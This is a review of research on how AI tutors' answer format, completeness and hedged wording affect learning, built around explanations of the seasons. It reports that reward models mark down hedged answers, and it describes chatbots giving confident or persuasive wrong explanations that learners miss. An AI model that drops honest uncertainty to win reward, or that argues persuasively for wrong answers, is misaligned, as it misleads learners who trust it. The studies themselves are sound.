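The wording of a heading probably matters too. Lemarié and colleagues contrast the heading "Pandas", which names a subject and leaves readers to work out the main point, with "Air Flow: Air Moves Faster across Top of Wing", which states the point. They complain that researchers have rarely examined such differences, and that some did not print the headings they used. The labels in answer (a), such as "Orbit" and "Hemispheres", also name subjects without stating a point.

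Studies also disagree about who benefits most. *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization* (Lorch and Lorch) found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. *Data for meta-analysis* (Richter, Scheiter and Eitel) pooled 27 studies of cues that link text to pictures and found an average effect of about 0.35 SD (a correlation of 0.17), with the greatest benefit for learners with little prior knowledge. But Schneider's larger meta-analysis found no statistically significant difference in retention effects between learners with low prior knowledge (0.42 SD) and those with high prior knowledge (0.67 SD). A tutoring company therefore could not safely assume that headings help only beginners.

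### Words that connect ideas

Headings show what a text is about and how it is divided. Connectives such as "because", "but" and "as a result" show how one statement relates to the next, and repeated terms show that two sentences concern the same thing. Connectives and repeated terms together make up a text's cohesion. In the sentence "It is warm there because sunlight hits it more directly", "because" shows the pupil that the sunlight causes the warmth. Without it, the pupil has to work out how the two facts are related.

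The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished two kinds of memory for a text. The textbase is a reader's memory of what the text said. The situation model is the reader's understanding of what the text describes, built by combining the text with existing knowledge. A pupil can repeat that the Earth's axis is tilted and still be unable to work out what would happen if it weren't. In *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) argue that the distinction has useful applications in teaching that educators have been slow to recognise.

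McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) tested both kinds of memory in two experiments with science texts. In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. Students did better with the version that made its overall structure clear and with the one that explained more, though the added explanation means that cohesion was not the only difference between the versions.

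The second experiment used four versions of a text: one with only local coherence (links between neighbouring sentences), one with only global coherence (links between each part and the overall theme), one with both and one with neither. The researchers also measured what students already knew about the subject. Free recall and questions about statements in the text mainly tested the textbase. Inference questions, problem-solving questions and a task of sorting key words into groups tested the situation model.

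The coherent text helped students who knew little about the subject, while the least coherent one helped those who knew a lot, but only on some of the tests. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) reports that everyone recalled more from the coherent text, but that knowledgeable students understood more deeply after reading a less coherent one. McNamara and colleagues argue that gaps in the text improved these students' understanding by forcing them to work out the missing relations themselves. In their view, overly explicit writing "prevents the audience from actively processing what we have to say".

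This finding suggests that bullets that leave out connections might help readers who know enough to fill the gaps, by making them think. A pupil who asks why there are seasons probably does not know enough. Answer (b) is a safer way to make that pupil think, because it states the mechanism before asking about Australia.

The benefit of less cohesive text for knowledgeable readers has also not appeared consistently across studies. A later experiment with 143 college students found it only among those who were less skilled at reading comprehension. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the cohesive text. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020), McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, found no such benefit when they randomly gave 511 high school students a more or less cohesive version of a reading test about ecosystems or women's suffrage.

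Average scores hardly differed. On ecosystems, students scored 46.1 percent with the more cohesive version and 45.3 percent with the less cohesive one; on women's suffrage, 33.9 and 34.4 percent. Prior knowledge strongly predicted scores but did not change the effect of cohesion. After the researchers controlled for knowledge and reading skill, cohesion had a small positive effect on the suffrage test. McCarthy and colleagues point out that they changed the texts throughout without checking whether the changes affected the information tested. That would make an effect harder to detect, but the result still makes it doubtful that a few extra connectives will help the average pupil much.

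The type of connective seems to matter too. Researchers in the Netherlands added or removed connectives in 20 real texts and tested the comprehension of 794 secondary pupils by asking them to fill in missing words. Across whole texts, the changes made no difference on average. But within the altered sentences, words of contrast such as "but" improved comprehension, and causal words such as "because" seemed to help slightly. Words that add another point, such as "secondly", reduced comprehension. In a separate analysis of the ten harder texts, connectives improved comprehension of the text as a whole. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that connectives are most useful when the material is difficult.

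A bullet, rather like "secondly", marks another item in a series without showing how it relates to the one before. The Dutch researchers did not test bullets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The seasons as a list and as prose

Here is one explanation of the seasons in prose, with a number at each causal link:

> The Earth's axis leans, and it keeps pointing the same way as the Earth goes round the Sun. As a result (1), the northern half leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December. Because of this lean, sunlight hits the northern half more directly in June (2) and the days there are longer (3). The direct sunlight and long days make it warm there (4). The southern half leans away from the Sun in June, so Australia has winter then (5).

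And here are the same facts as a list, in the style of answer (a):

> - **Tilt:** The Earth's axis leans and keeps pointing the same way.
> - **Orbit:** The Earth goes round the Sun.
> - **Direction:** The northern half leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December.
> - **Sunlight:** Sunlight hits the northern half more directly in June.
> - **Day length:** The northern half has longer days in June.
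> - **Temperature:** The northern half is warm in June.
> - **Australia:** The southern half leans away from the Sun in June, so Australia has winter then.

| Causal link | Wording in the prose | In the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The fixed tilt and the orbit change which half leans towards the Sun | "As a result" | Lost |
| 2. The lean makes the sunlight more direct | "Because of this lean" | Lost |
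| 3. The lean makes the days longer | "Because of this lean" | Lost |
| 4. Direct sunlight and long days make it warm | "make it warm" | Lost |
| 5. The lean away from the Sun gives Australia winter | "so" | Kept |

The list still repeats "June" and "the northern half", so the pupil can see that these things happen at the same time and in the same place, but not which causes which. A pupil who believes summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun could read that the northern half "leans towards the Sun" and is warm, and easily conclude that leaning brings it closer to the heat. Nothing in the list contradicts this. The prose does not mention distance either, but it gives the actual reasons for the warmth.

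The fifth link remains because its cause and effect are in the same bullet. A writer could keep the others in the same way, for example by changing the temperature bullet to "The northern half is warm in June because the sunlight is more direct and the days are longer". But bullets make such links easy to leave out, because a list of separate statements looks complete without them.

So if such a list did harm learning, the missing connections would be a more likely cause than the bullets. The flyer and recipe experiments changed the layout but kept the items the same, while the cohesion experiments changed the wording of continuous text. To separate the two causes for an explanation like this one, researchers would need to compare four versions (prose and bullets, each with and without the causal words) using a delayed test in which pupils apply the idea.

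### Matching the format to the content

Lists are most useful for items that are alike and that readers may need to find again. Seki's *Using Lists to Improve Text Access* reports two experiments comparing lists that put each point on its own line with lists that ran on continuously. People recalled the separated lists better and understood them faster. When they reread, they could go straight to the point they wanted, whereas readers of continuous lists tended to go back through the text in order. People use packing lists, tables of irregular verbs and steps for setting up a microscope in this way. Numbering also shows the order of steps, which is often the only relation between them that a reader needs to know.

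When a text explains causes or makes an argument, the reader has to understand how one statement produces or supports another. The cohesion research gives some reason to use connected prose for such texts, particularly when the material is hard and the learner is new to it. This prose can still have headings. A long explanation of the seasons could have a heading like "The tilt changes how directly sunlight arrives" above a paragraph that explains how, showing the structure while keeping the connections between statements clear.

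ODPHP's *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, US government guidance on writing health information for the web, recommends short paragraphs, bullets and short lists because people with limited literacy skills may skip anything that looks dense. This advice is about getting people to read and does not come from a test of learning, but a pupil who skips a paragraph won't benefit from its connectives. For a struggling reader, a few short bullets that still explain the causes might work better than a solid block of prose.

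## Does a more complete explanation teach more?

An explanation can be complete because it includes every step of the reasoning, or because it mentions every fact related to the topic. Beginners usually learn more when they get all the steps. Extra facts seem to help them much less, and students learn slightly less when the extra facts are interesting but irrelevant. Students who already know the subject often learn more from less explanation, and even beginners can learn less when an answer leaves them nothing to work out.

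### Counting the ideas

A pupil can learn some facts one at a time, such as the French words for "dog" and "cat". Other ideas make sense only in relation to one another. Psychologists call the number of ideas a learner must hold in mind together "element interactivity". Explaining why the Northern Hemisphere has summer in June and winter in December takes about seven such ideas.

| Idea | Answer (a) | Answer (b) |
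|---|---|---|
| 1. The Earth's axis leans | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The axis keeps pointing the same way | No | Yes |
| 3. The Earth goes round the Sun | Yes | Yes |
| 4. So the northern half leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December | No | Yes |
| 5. Sunlight is more direct in summer | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Days are longer in summer | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Direct sunlight and long days make summer warm | No | Yes |

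Answer (a) contains only four of the seven ideas that explain the seasons. It also covers seven other points: the opposite seasons of the two hemispheres, the date when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the conclusion that distance is not the main cause, the local climate, the places without four seasons, the definition of a season's start, and the collision. Someone else might divide the sentences differently, but answer (a) would still cover more ideas in total and fewer that explain the seasons.

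In answer (b), the pupil has to combine the first three ideas to reach the fourth. The fourth then serves as a single idea from which the other three follow, so the pupil needs to hold about four ideas in mind at once. Most of the extra points in answer (a) don't interact in this way. Sweller and colleagues report that the effects predicted by cognitive load theory typically disappear when element interactivity is low, so the number of ideas in answer (a), eleven, won't by itself overload a pupil. But a beginner may not be able to tell which ideas belong to the explanation, and may try to connect the tilt with the distance in January.

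An astronomy student, who already knows the first four ideas as one, would have fewer to hold in mind.

### Repetition and irrelevant detail

Giving learners the same information twice can reduce learning, which researchers call the redundancy effect. Sweller and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment with a diagram of how blood flows through the heart, the lungs and the rest of the body. Learners who studied only the diagram did better than those who also had written statements of the same flow. The proposed reason is that the second group spent effort on both the text and the diagram before discovering that they matched. A similar problem could arise when a chat model follows a paragraph with a bulleted summary of the same points. Answer (a) hardly repeats itself, so the redundancy effect gives little reason to expect that answer to harm learning.

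Irrelevant detail is a more likely problem. Researchers use the term "seductive details" for interesting but irrelevant information, such as a joke or a cat video in a lesson. In *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020), Washington State University reports its researchers' meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students. Students learned less when seductive details were included. The usual explanation is that these details take up attention and working memory that the main content needs.

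The harm seems to be small. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, combined 177 effect sizes from 50 studies and found an average loss of 0.16 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 56 percent of students taught without the details would score higher than the average student taught with them. The loss was largest for comprehension, followed by recall and transfer.

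Some individual experiments find no loss of learning. Turgeon (2019) added interesting sentences to a factual text and found that they took readers extra time without improving learning or interest. Rey (2012), in *How seductive are decorative elements in learning material?*, gave 95 undergraduates a text on a social psychology theory with different amounts of decoration. The decoration had no significant effect on retention, transfer or reading time.

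*Seductive details*, Learning & the Brain's summary of the 2020 meta-analysis, written for teachers, reports that such details cause more trouble for novices and in very short lessons. A pupil reading a single answer about an unfamiliar topic is in effect a novice in a very short lesson. But only the remark about the collision in answer (a) is clearly a seductive detail. Many of the other extras, like the bullet on oceans and winds, are relevant but unnecessary, and the experiments on seductive details don't show how much harm such points do.

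### Breaking an explanation into parts

A teacher can also keep all the content but divide it into parts with pauses between them, so learners can take in one part before the next arrives. This is called segmenting. *Expertise reversal effect*, an online encyclopedia article, describes a 2011 experiment by Spanjers and colleagues that used animations. Segmenting reduced mental effort for learners who knew little about the subject but did not help those who knew a lot. Test performance did not differ.

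Sweller and colleagues note that breaking material into segments typically helps with information that disappears, such as speech or animation, but not with information that stays in view. A pupil can stop at any point in a written answer, so splitting it into bullets probably adds little of this benefit. A tutor that speaks aloud has more reason to pause between parts of an explanation.

A different technique is to teach the parts separately before showing how they fit together. Sweller and colleagues list it among the established ways to manage cognitive load, citing work from 2002. It offers some support for starting with a list such as answer (a), if a second explanation then connects the parts.

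### Worked examples

Research on worked examples offers the best evidence for thorough explanation. In one problem that Sweller and colleagues use, a car accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute and reaches 2 km per minute, and the student must work out how far it has travelled. A worked example would include the solution. The speed rises steadily from 0 to 2 km per minute, so the average is 1 km per minute and the car travels 1 km.

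Without the solution, a beginner has to compare the given information with the goal, look for a rule that connects them and keep track of any steps in between. This search takes up working memory that the beginner could use to learn the method. A meta-analysis of 55 studies in mathematics found that worked examples improved performance by 0.48 SD on average. That is about three times the average loss from seductive details, though the two figures come from different kinds of lessons.

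Adding further explanation to a worked example helps much less. A review of 21 experiments found that such explanations helped only minimally on average, although they helped more with concepts than with procedures. They also did not reliably work better than other methods, such as having learners explain the examples to themselves. The seasons are a conceptual topic, so an explanation might help more there than the average suggests.

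A learner can also skim a worked example without thinking about it. To prevent this, van Merriënboer and Krammer proposed in 1987 giving programming students partly written programs to finish. A teacher can leave out more of the solution as students improve. Answer (b) leaves a similar gap with its question about Australia.

### What the learner already knows

Help that beginners need can hinder more advanced learners. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that beginners may resort to trial and error on unfamiliar kinds of problems. A step-by-step explanation spares them this search, but an experienced learner has to read familiar steps and match them to what they already know. According to *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a newsletter article about the paper that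 named the effect, text that helped inexperienced trainees can be redundant for people who know more.

The most recent figures come from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, covering 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 SD better with high support than with low support, while those with a lot did 0.428 SD worse. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies covered primary schools.

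These figures give a rough idea of what a tutor loses by treating everyone alike. Suppose that half its users are beginners and half already know the subject. Compared with low support for everyone, high support for everyone changes average learning by

0.5 × 0.505 − 0.5 × 0.428 ≈ 0.04 SD.

If the tutor gives high support only to beginners, the average gain is 0.5 × 0.505 ≈ 0.25 SD. High support for everyone does more good than harm only if beginners make up more than about 46 percent of users.

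The calculation suggests that fitting the amount of help to the learner matters more than choosing one amount for everyone. It doesn't measure the effect of a longer answer, because real learners don't divide into two groups and support in these studies covers many kinds of guidance. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, notes that the findings fit well with research begun in the 1960s on how the best teaching method depends on the learner.

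### Leaving work for the learner

One reason to leave something out of an explanation is to reduce cognitive load. Another is that people may learn by doing the reasoning themselves, which a full answer makes unnecessary.

Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, studied how much of a tutor's value comes from explaining. Eleven tutors each helped one eighth-grade student through an 86-sentence text about the circulatory system. Explanations made up 53 percent of what the tutors said, an average of 327 statements per session. After accounting for prior knowledge and reading ability, the researchers found that the amount of explanation correlated with shallow but not deep learning. Only the students' comments on their own understanding correlated with deep learning.

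A week later, each tutor taught a different student and was told to hold back explanations and feedback. The tutors instead used prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?" Explanations fell to 7 per session, while the students' statements rose from 206 to 375. The two groups' test scores did not differ significantly in any of the four categories of question. Students whose tutors explained freely answered 64, 45, 35 and 31 percent correctly, from the shallowest category to the deepest, and students whose tutors prompted them answered 65, 46, 33 and 41 percent correctly.

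With only 11 students in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The tutors also had a session of practice before they began prompting. Students in both groups could read the text, and those with prompting tutors read from it far more often. A pupil who asks a chat model about the seasons may have nothing else to read, so an answer made up entirely of prompts would be much riskier.

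The tutors' explanations did teach the facts they contained. Chi and colleagues identified test questions whose answers nine of the tutors had told their students. On those questions, students who had heard the answers earned 75 percent of the available points, while students whom the same tutors had prompted earned 44 percent. Since overall scores were similar, the prompted students must have done better on the other questions.

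The study also provides a rough test of whether extra coverage helps. About 46 percent of the tutors' explanation statements went beyond the text, often into diseases and health. The deepest test questions were about health, yet students who had heard this extra material scored no higher on them than students who hadn't. The material was relevant, much like the unnecessary points in answer (a), but it seems to have helped little.

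Prompting can make up for missing explanations partly because it leads students to explain the material to themselves, working out why each step follows and how it fits what they already know. Chi and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which students prompted to do this with a text on the circulatory system scored about 0.37 SD higher than students who read the text twice. However, the prompted students also spent about an hour longer on it.

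A later meta-analysis of 64 studies with 5,917 participants found that prompting or instructing learners to self-explain improved learning by 0.55 SD. The benefit was 0.67 SD over learners who received no additional explanation and 0.35 SD over learners who received a ready-made one. A ready-made explanation therefore probably provides part of the benefit, but self-explanation does more than add missing content, because learners who were given an explanation learned less than those who produced their own.

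Some of the advantage of self-explaining may come from the extra time it takes. The benefit was 0.72 SD where self-explaining took longer and 0.41 SD where the times were similar, although this difference was not statistically significant. In one study of primary pupils learning mathematics, self-explaining brought little advantage over spending the same time on more practice problems. Self-explaining can also fail when learners don't know enough to explain the material correctly.

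Learners might gain the benefits of both methods by explaining first and having a correct explanation available to check. Schworm and Renkl (2002), in *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, tested a similar arrangement. Eighty student teachers learned to design worked examples with a computer program. Some had to write down why one example was better than another, some could click a button for an explanation, some had both, and some had neither. They then took a test scored out of 34.

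| | No explanations available | Explanations available |
|---|---|---|
| Not prompted to self-explain | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| Prompted to self-explain | 25.8 | 23.9 |

Explanations raised the average by 2.4 points for students working without prompts and lowered it by 1.9 points for those with prompts. The prompted students also wrote less when explanations were available, making about 17 substantive comments instead of 20. Students with prompts spent about twice as long on the program, but Schworm and Renkl found no significant correlation between time and test scores. Students with explanations and no prompts felt they had learned the most, but they scored lower than either group with prompts.

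Schworm and Renkl relate this to earlier research on feedback, in which learners who could easily look up the right answer put less effort into working it out. The same temptation could undermine retrieval practice, in which learners recall something from memory instead of rereading it. A chat model can give an explanation at any moment. Even when a tutor starts with a good question, some of the question's benefit may be lost if the full answer appears underneath.

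### When to explain

An explanation may teach more after the learner has become stuck. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring. Students seldom learned unless they were stuck, whatever the tutor explained. When they were stuck, explanations were sometimes associated with learning. This is a correlation, and students who recognise that they are stuck may differ from those who don't.

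The experiment in *Are instructional explanations more effective in the context of an impasse?* (2008) gives firmer evidence. Two groups read the same explanation, but one group was first alerted to a conflict between the text and their own ideas. That group recalled more correct information, produced more solutions to transfer problems and showed fewer mistaken ideas.

If a pupil thinks summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, a tutor could point out that Australia and Britain are almost exactly the same distance from the Sun but have opposite seasons. This would give the pupil a reason to want the explanation about tilt. Answer (a) contains the facts needed to make this point, but it presents them in separate bullets alongside five others.

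Productive failure takes this idea further by having students attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. Chen and Kalyuga (2019) reviewed such studies and note that supporters report long-term benefits, while research based on cognitive load theory has consistently favoured teaching first. They suggest that the better order may depend on element interactivity (how many linked ideas a student must consider at once), the type of knowledge and what students already know. Explaining the seasons requires a beginner to combine several ideas, so asking for a complete theory first might leave the pupil lost. A smaller question, such as whether distance could explain Australia's seasons, seems safer.

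Once a learner has made a mistake, some explanation is usually better than none. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that people learned more from worked solutions containing mistakes when they received an explanation of the mistake or a prompt to explain it than when they got neither. A tutor that keeps its feedback brief by only marking an answer wrong would probably teach less than one that also addresses why it is wrong.

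### How far to trust cognitive load theory

Critics of cognitive load theory say that load is hard to measure and that the theory can accommodate almost any result. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many early experiments did not try to measure load. Researchers used the theory to design a teaching method and took improved learning as support for the theory.

Researchers have also revised the theory when results didn't fit it. Practising on varied problems increases load but can improve transfer, which at first seemed to contradict earlier findings that reducing load helps. To explain this, researchers introduced germane load, a productive kind of load, and assumed that it would replace any extraneous load a teacher removed. Total load should then have stayed the same, but numerous studies found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now define germane load as the working memory a learner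 devotes to the material itself, so it doesn't add to the total.

These categories are so flexible that someone could use them to explain any result for answer (a) after the fact. They could say the extra bullets encouraged useful thinking if pupils learned more, or added extraneous load if pupils learned less.

Researchers have also used the theory to make predictions that could have failed. In 1994, Paas and van Merriënboer predicted that varied geometry problems would help students who were studying worked examples, because they had working memory to spare, but hinder students who had to solve the problems themselves. They found this pattern in their experiment. Even if a lighter load on working memory isn't the reason, beginners still do better with worked examples, so the differences in test scores remain useful evidence.

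### What to expect from an exhaustive answer

The research predicts that a beginner asking about the seasons would learn less from answer (a) than from answer (b), mainly because (a) omits three of the seven ideas that make up the explanation. If a chat model explained all seven ideas clearly and then added the seven extra points, the extras would probably reduce learning only slightly. A trial comparing that answer with one without the extras would need about 600 pupils in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.16 SD.

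A pupil who already understands the seasons and is revising for a test would probably gain more from a question about a planet with an upright axis than from either explanation. A long answer could do the most harm when it supplies a next step that the pupil could have worked out alone. A pupil who has tried and got stuck can make better use of a full explanation, particularly one that addresses the mistake that got them stuck.

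A chat model can't tell from the question "Why are there seasons?" alone which of these pupils is asking, so it has to guess if it covers everything in its first reply. A tutor can instead explain the main steps, ask about Australia and use the pupil's reply to decide what to explain next.

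## Does hedged wording help or hinder a learner?

Hedged wording makes people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, which matters because learners seldom notice a tutor's errors without help. But hedging can also make people reject correct answers, so it probably helps most when the tutor reserves it for claims that may be wrong. Only one of the experiments below tested what people learn from a chatbot that hedges, and its results were mixed.

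### One sentence, hedged three ways

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | The northern half is warm in June because sunlight hits it more directly and the days are longer. |
| Useful hedge | The northern half is warm in June because sunlight hits it more directly and the days are longer, but places near the equator are about as warm in December. |
| Useless hedge | The northern half may be warm in June because sunlight possibly hits it more directly and the days are longer, though there could be other explanations. |
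| Vague | The northern half can be warmer at some times of year because of various factors involving the Sun. |

A caveat is useful when it tells a pupil in Singapore why the weather there doesn't fit the explanation of the seasons. Casting doubt on facts that nobody disputes is useless, and a pupil who thinks distance from the Sun causes the seasons could count that idea among the "other explanations". The vague sentence is true, but it leaves out everything the pupil asked about.

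Stating uncertainty is useful where experts are unsure, as with the collision in answer (a). But even good caveats add to the reading, and research on extra detail suggests that a string of them could slightly hinder learning.

### Hedges in textbook prose

In *Metadiscourse and the Recall of Modality Markers*, Vande Kopple and Shoemaker (1988) added modality markers (words such as "perhaps" that show how sure a writer is) to two informative paragraphs. They tested recall immediately after reading, so the experiment did not measure lasting learning.

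*Hedges and Readers* describes an experiment with passages from a science textbook and a social studies textbook. The hedges were personal (e.g. "I suspect that") or impersonal (e.g. "it is possible that"), appeared in the first half of the passage, the second half or both, and had low or high intensity. That makes twelve ways to hedge the same passage, and a result for one may not hold for the others. For example, answer (a) hedges only in its last paragraph, while a chat model that opens with "I'm not sure, but" hedges at the start.

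### How wording changes trust in an AI

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They had the AI's help while answering, so the result doesn't show that they learned more.

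Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68 percent with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". Readers may also misjudge how much doubt a phrase expresses. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80 percent, while people take it to mean about 65 percent.

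Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They measured the chance that a reader has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent is guessing. Readers of ordinary explanations from three models scored 59 or 60 percent. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent, so the explanations left out information about reliability that those probabilities contained.

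In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations at three levels of stated confidence and three lengths. More confident wording made readers more confident, as it should. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54 percent for long explanations, against 57 percent for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]"). A long answer may therefore seem more reliable than it is.

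Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at judging which answers to trust, but they did not answer more questions correctly. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A pupil who learns that an explanation is doubtful also needs another source to consult.

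Telling a model how sure to sound can also change the content of its answer. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When it was told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that collisions conserve velocity, when in fact they conserve momentum. Current models would probably avoid both mistakes, but developers who tell a model to hedge should check the accuracy of its answers as well as their tone.

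### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also express doubt by giving reasons why the answer might be wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that few of them could solve. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of about 25 people saw different explanations.

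| What participants saw with the answer | Said it helped | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
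| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, and those who read it also accepted wrong answers most often. After allowing for differences between participants and between problems, their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times those of people who saw both sides (p = 0.017). The helpfulness rating measured whether the explanation made it clearer how the AI reached its answer, not how much participants thought they had learned.

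The study does not show that a one-sided argument is worse than no explanation. The 95 percent confidence intervals for accepting wrong answers overlap almost completely (48 to 67 percent with the argument, 44 to 64 percent with nothing). Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst:

- No explanation: 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4) = 47.3 percent
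- One-sided argument: 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0) = 43.9 percent

Participants who saw the one-sided argument accepted wrong answers slightly more often and right answers much more often. The evidence for a difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations is stronger, but this was one of 15 comparisons in the analysis, and the groups were small.

The two-sided explanations could also be twice as long, with up to 250 words for each side. Length probably does not explain their advantage, because longer explanations made Steyvers's readers more trusting. The arguments against an answer were not always good. In one example, the AI solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was a list of mistakes someone could have made, such as mistaking an even function for an odd one. Palod and colleagues did not test whether reading such a list teaches any mathematics.

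Prior knowledge may also matter. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 45.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong when they saw both sides, compared with 53.6 percent when they saw the one-sided argument. People who said they already knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80 percent of the time with no explanation, but 61.5 percent of the time when they saw both sides. These subgroups are too small for firm conclusions, but the pattern resembles the expertise reversal effect.

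### How often learners notice a tutor's errors

Learners may need hedges because they often miss a tutor's mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, with a small bonus for reporting them. They had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens, 2025), a news release from Li's university.

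Participants who encountered chatbot errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those who didn't. Unnoticed errors also harmed learning. Some people checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which does not work for a beginner. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, which is some reason to think an honest hedge would help.

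Other studies also suggest that students may miss an AI's errors when the material is new to them. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), students asked an AI assistant about a machine learning lecture. Two experts later found some factual errors in its answers, but no student had mentioned one in a message. Noticing an error does not always make a student wary. Computer science students in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) gave a tutor lower ratings after a mistake but usually explained the mistake away. One student whose AI tutor had approved a wrong answer called the mistake "expected".

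Children are sometimes much better at spotting errors. *When the robotic maths tutor is wrong* reports that most of 77 primary pupils could tell a robot's right answers from its wrong ones. The questions were school mathematics, which a pupil may already know how to work out. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an analysis of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing ones that "silently" teach a wrong concept. In one answer, the AI invented birds and fish for a question about cats and dogs, which a student would notice. In eight others, it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. A student just learning the distinction would probably believe these answers.

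Errors that learners notice may even help them learn. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback or mathematics feedback that was always right, wrong half the time, or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still gained more than those who received none, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent longer on the problems. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. A good tutor makes errors much less often than either of these groups saw, so its pupils have less reason to watch for them.

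### What a warning is worth

Many chatbots carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a notice on 252 seventh-grade pupils in Tokyo who were practising equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils were told that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically, while the rest were told only to read its messages carefully. All of the fox's hints were correct.

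Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints than those who did not (1.09 per step versus 0.75), but the two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time per step. The pupils who saw the warning may have wanted to check one hint against another, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so Nagashima and colleagues could not report whether the warning affected learning.

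A warning on every answer hinders learners if it makes them reject correct explanations. Suppose a tutor is right 95 times out of 100, and learners accept its answers at the rates Palod and colleagues measured.

| | One-sided argument | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 95 | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Arguing both sides every time would prevent about 0.6 wrong acceptances and cause learners to reject 6 right answers. Doing so would be worthwhile only if believing a wrong explanation did about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the two were equally harmful, arguing both sides would be worthwhile only if the tutor was right less than about 64 percent of the time. These estimates are rough because people would probably accept more answers from a tutor that was usually right, and the difference in accepting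 right answers was not statistically significant.

A tutor could mostly avoid this drawback by expressing doubt only when its internal confidence is low. But reward models tend to mark down hedged answers, which may discourage even these well-placed hedges.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the effect on learning. Its chatbot taught a STEM subject and expressed uncertainty in every reply, so learners could not use that uncertainty to decide which replies to check. They adopted fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, but the effects on learning outcomes were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that the expressed uncertainty needs to be more credible and that learners who turn away from a chatbot need another way to stay engaged.

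None of these experiments measured what people learn from an AI that hedges only where it is likely to be wrong, and none compared hedged with unhedged AI explanations on a later test taken without help.

### Caveats and vagueness

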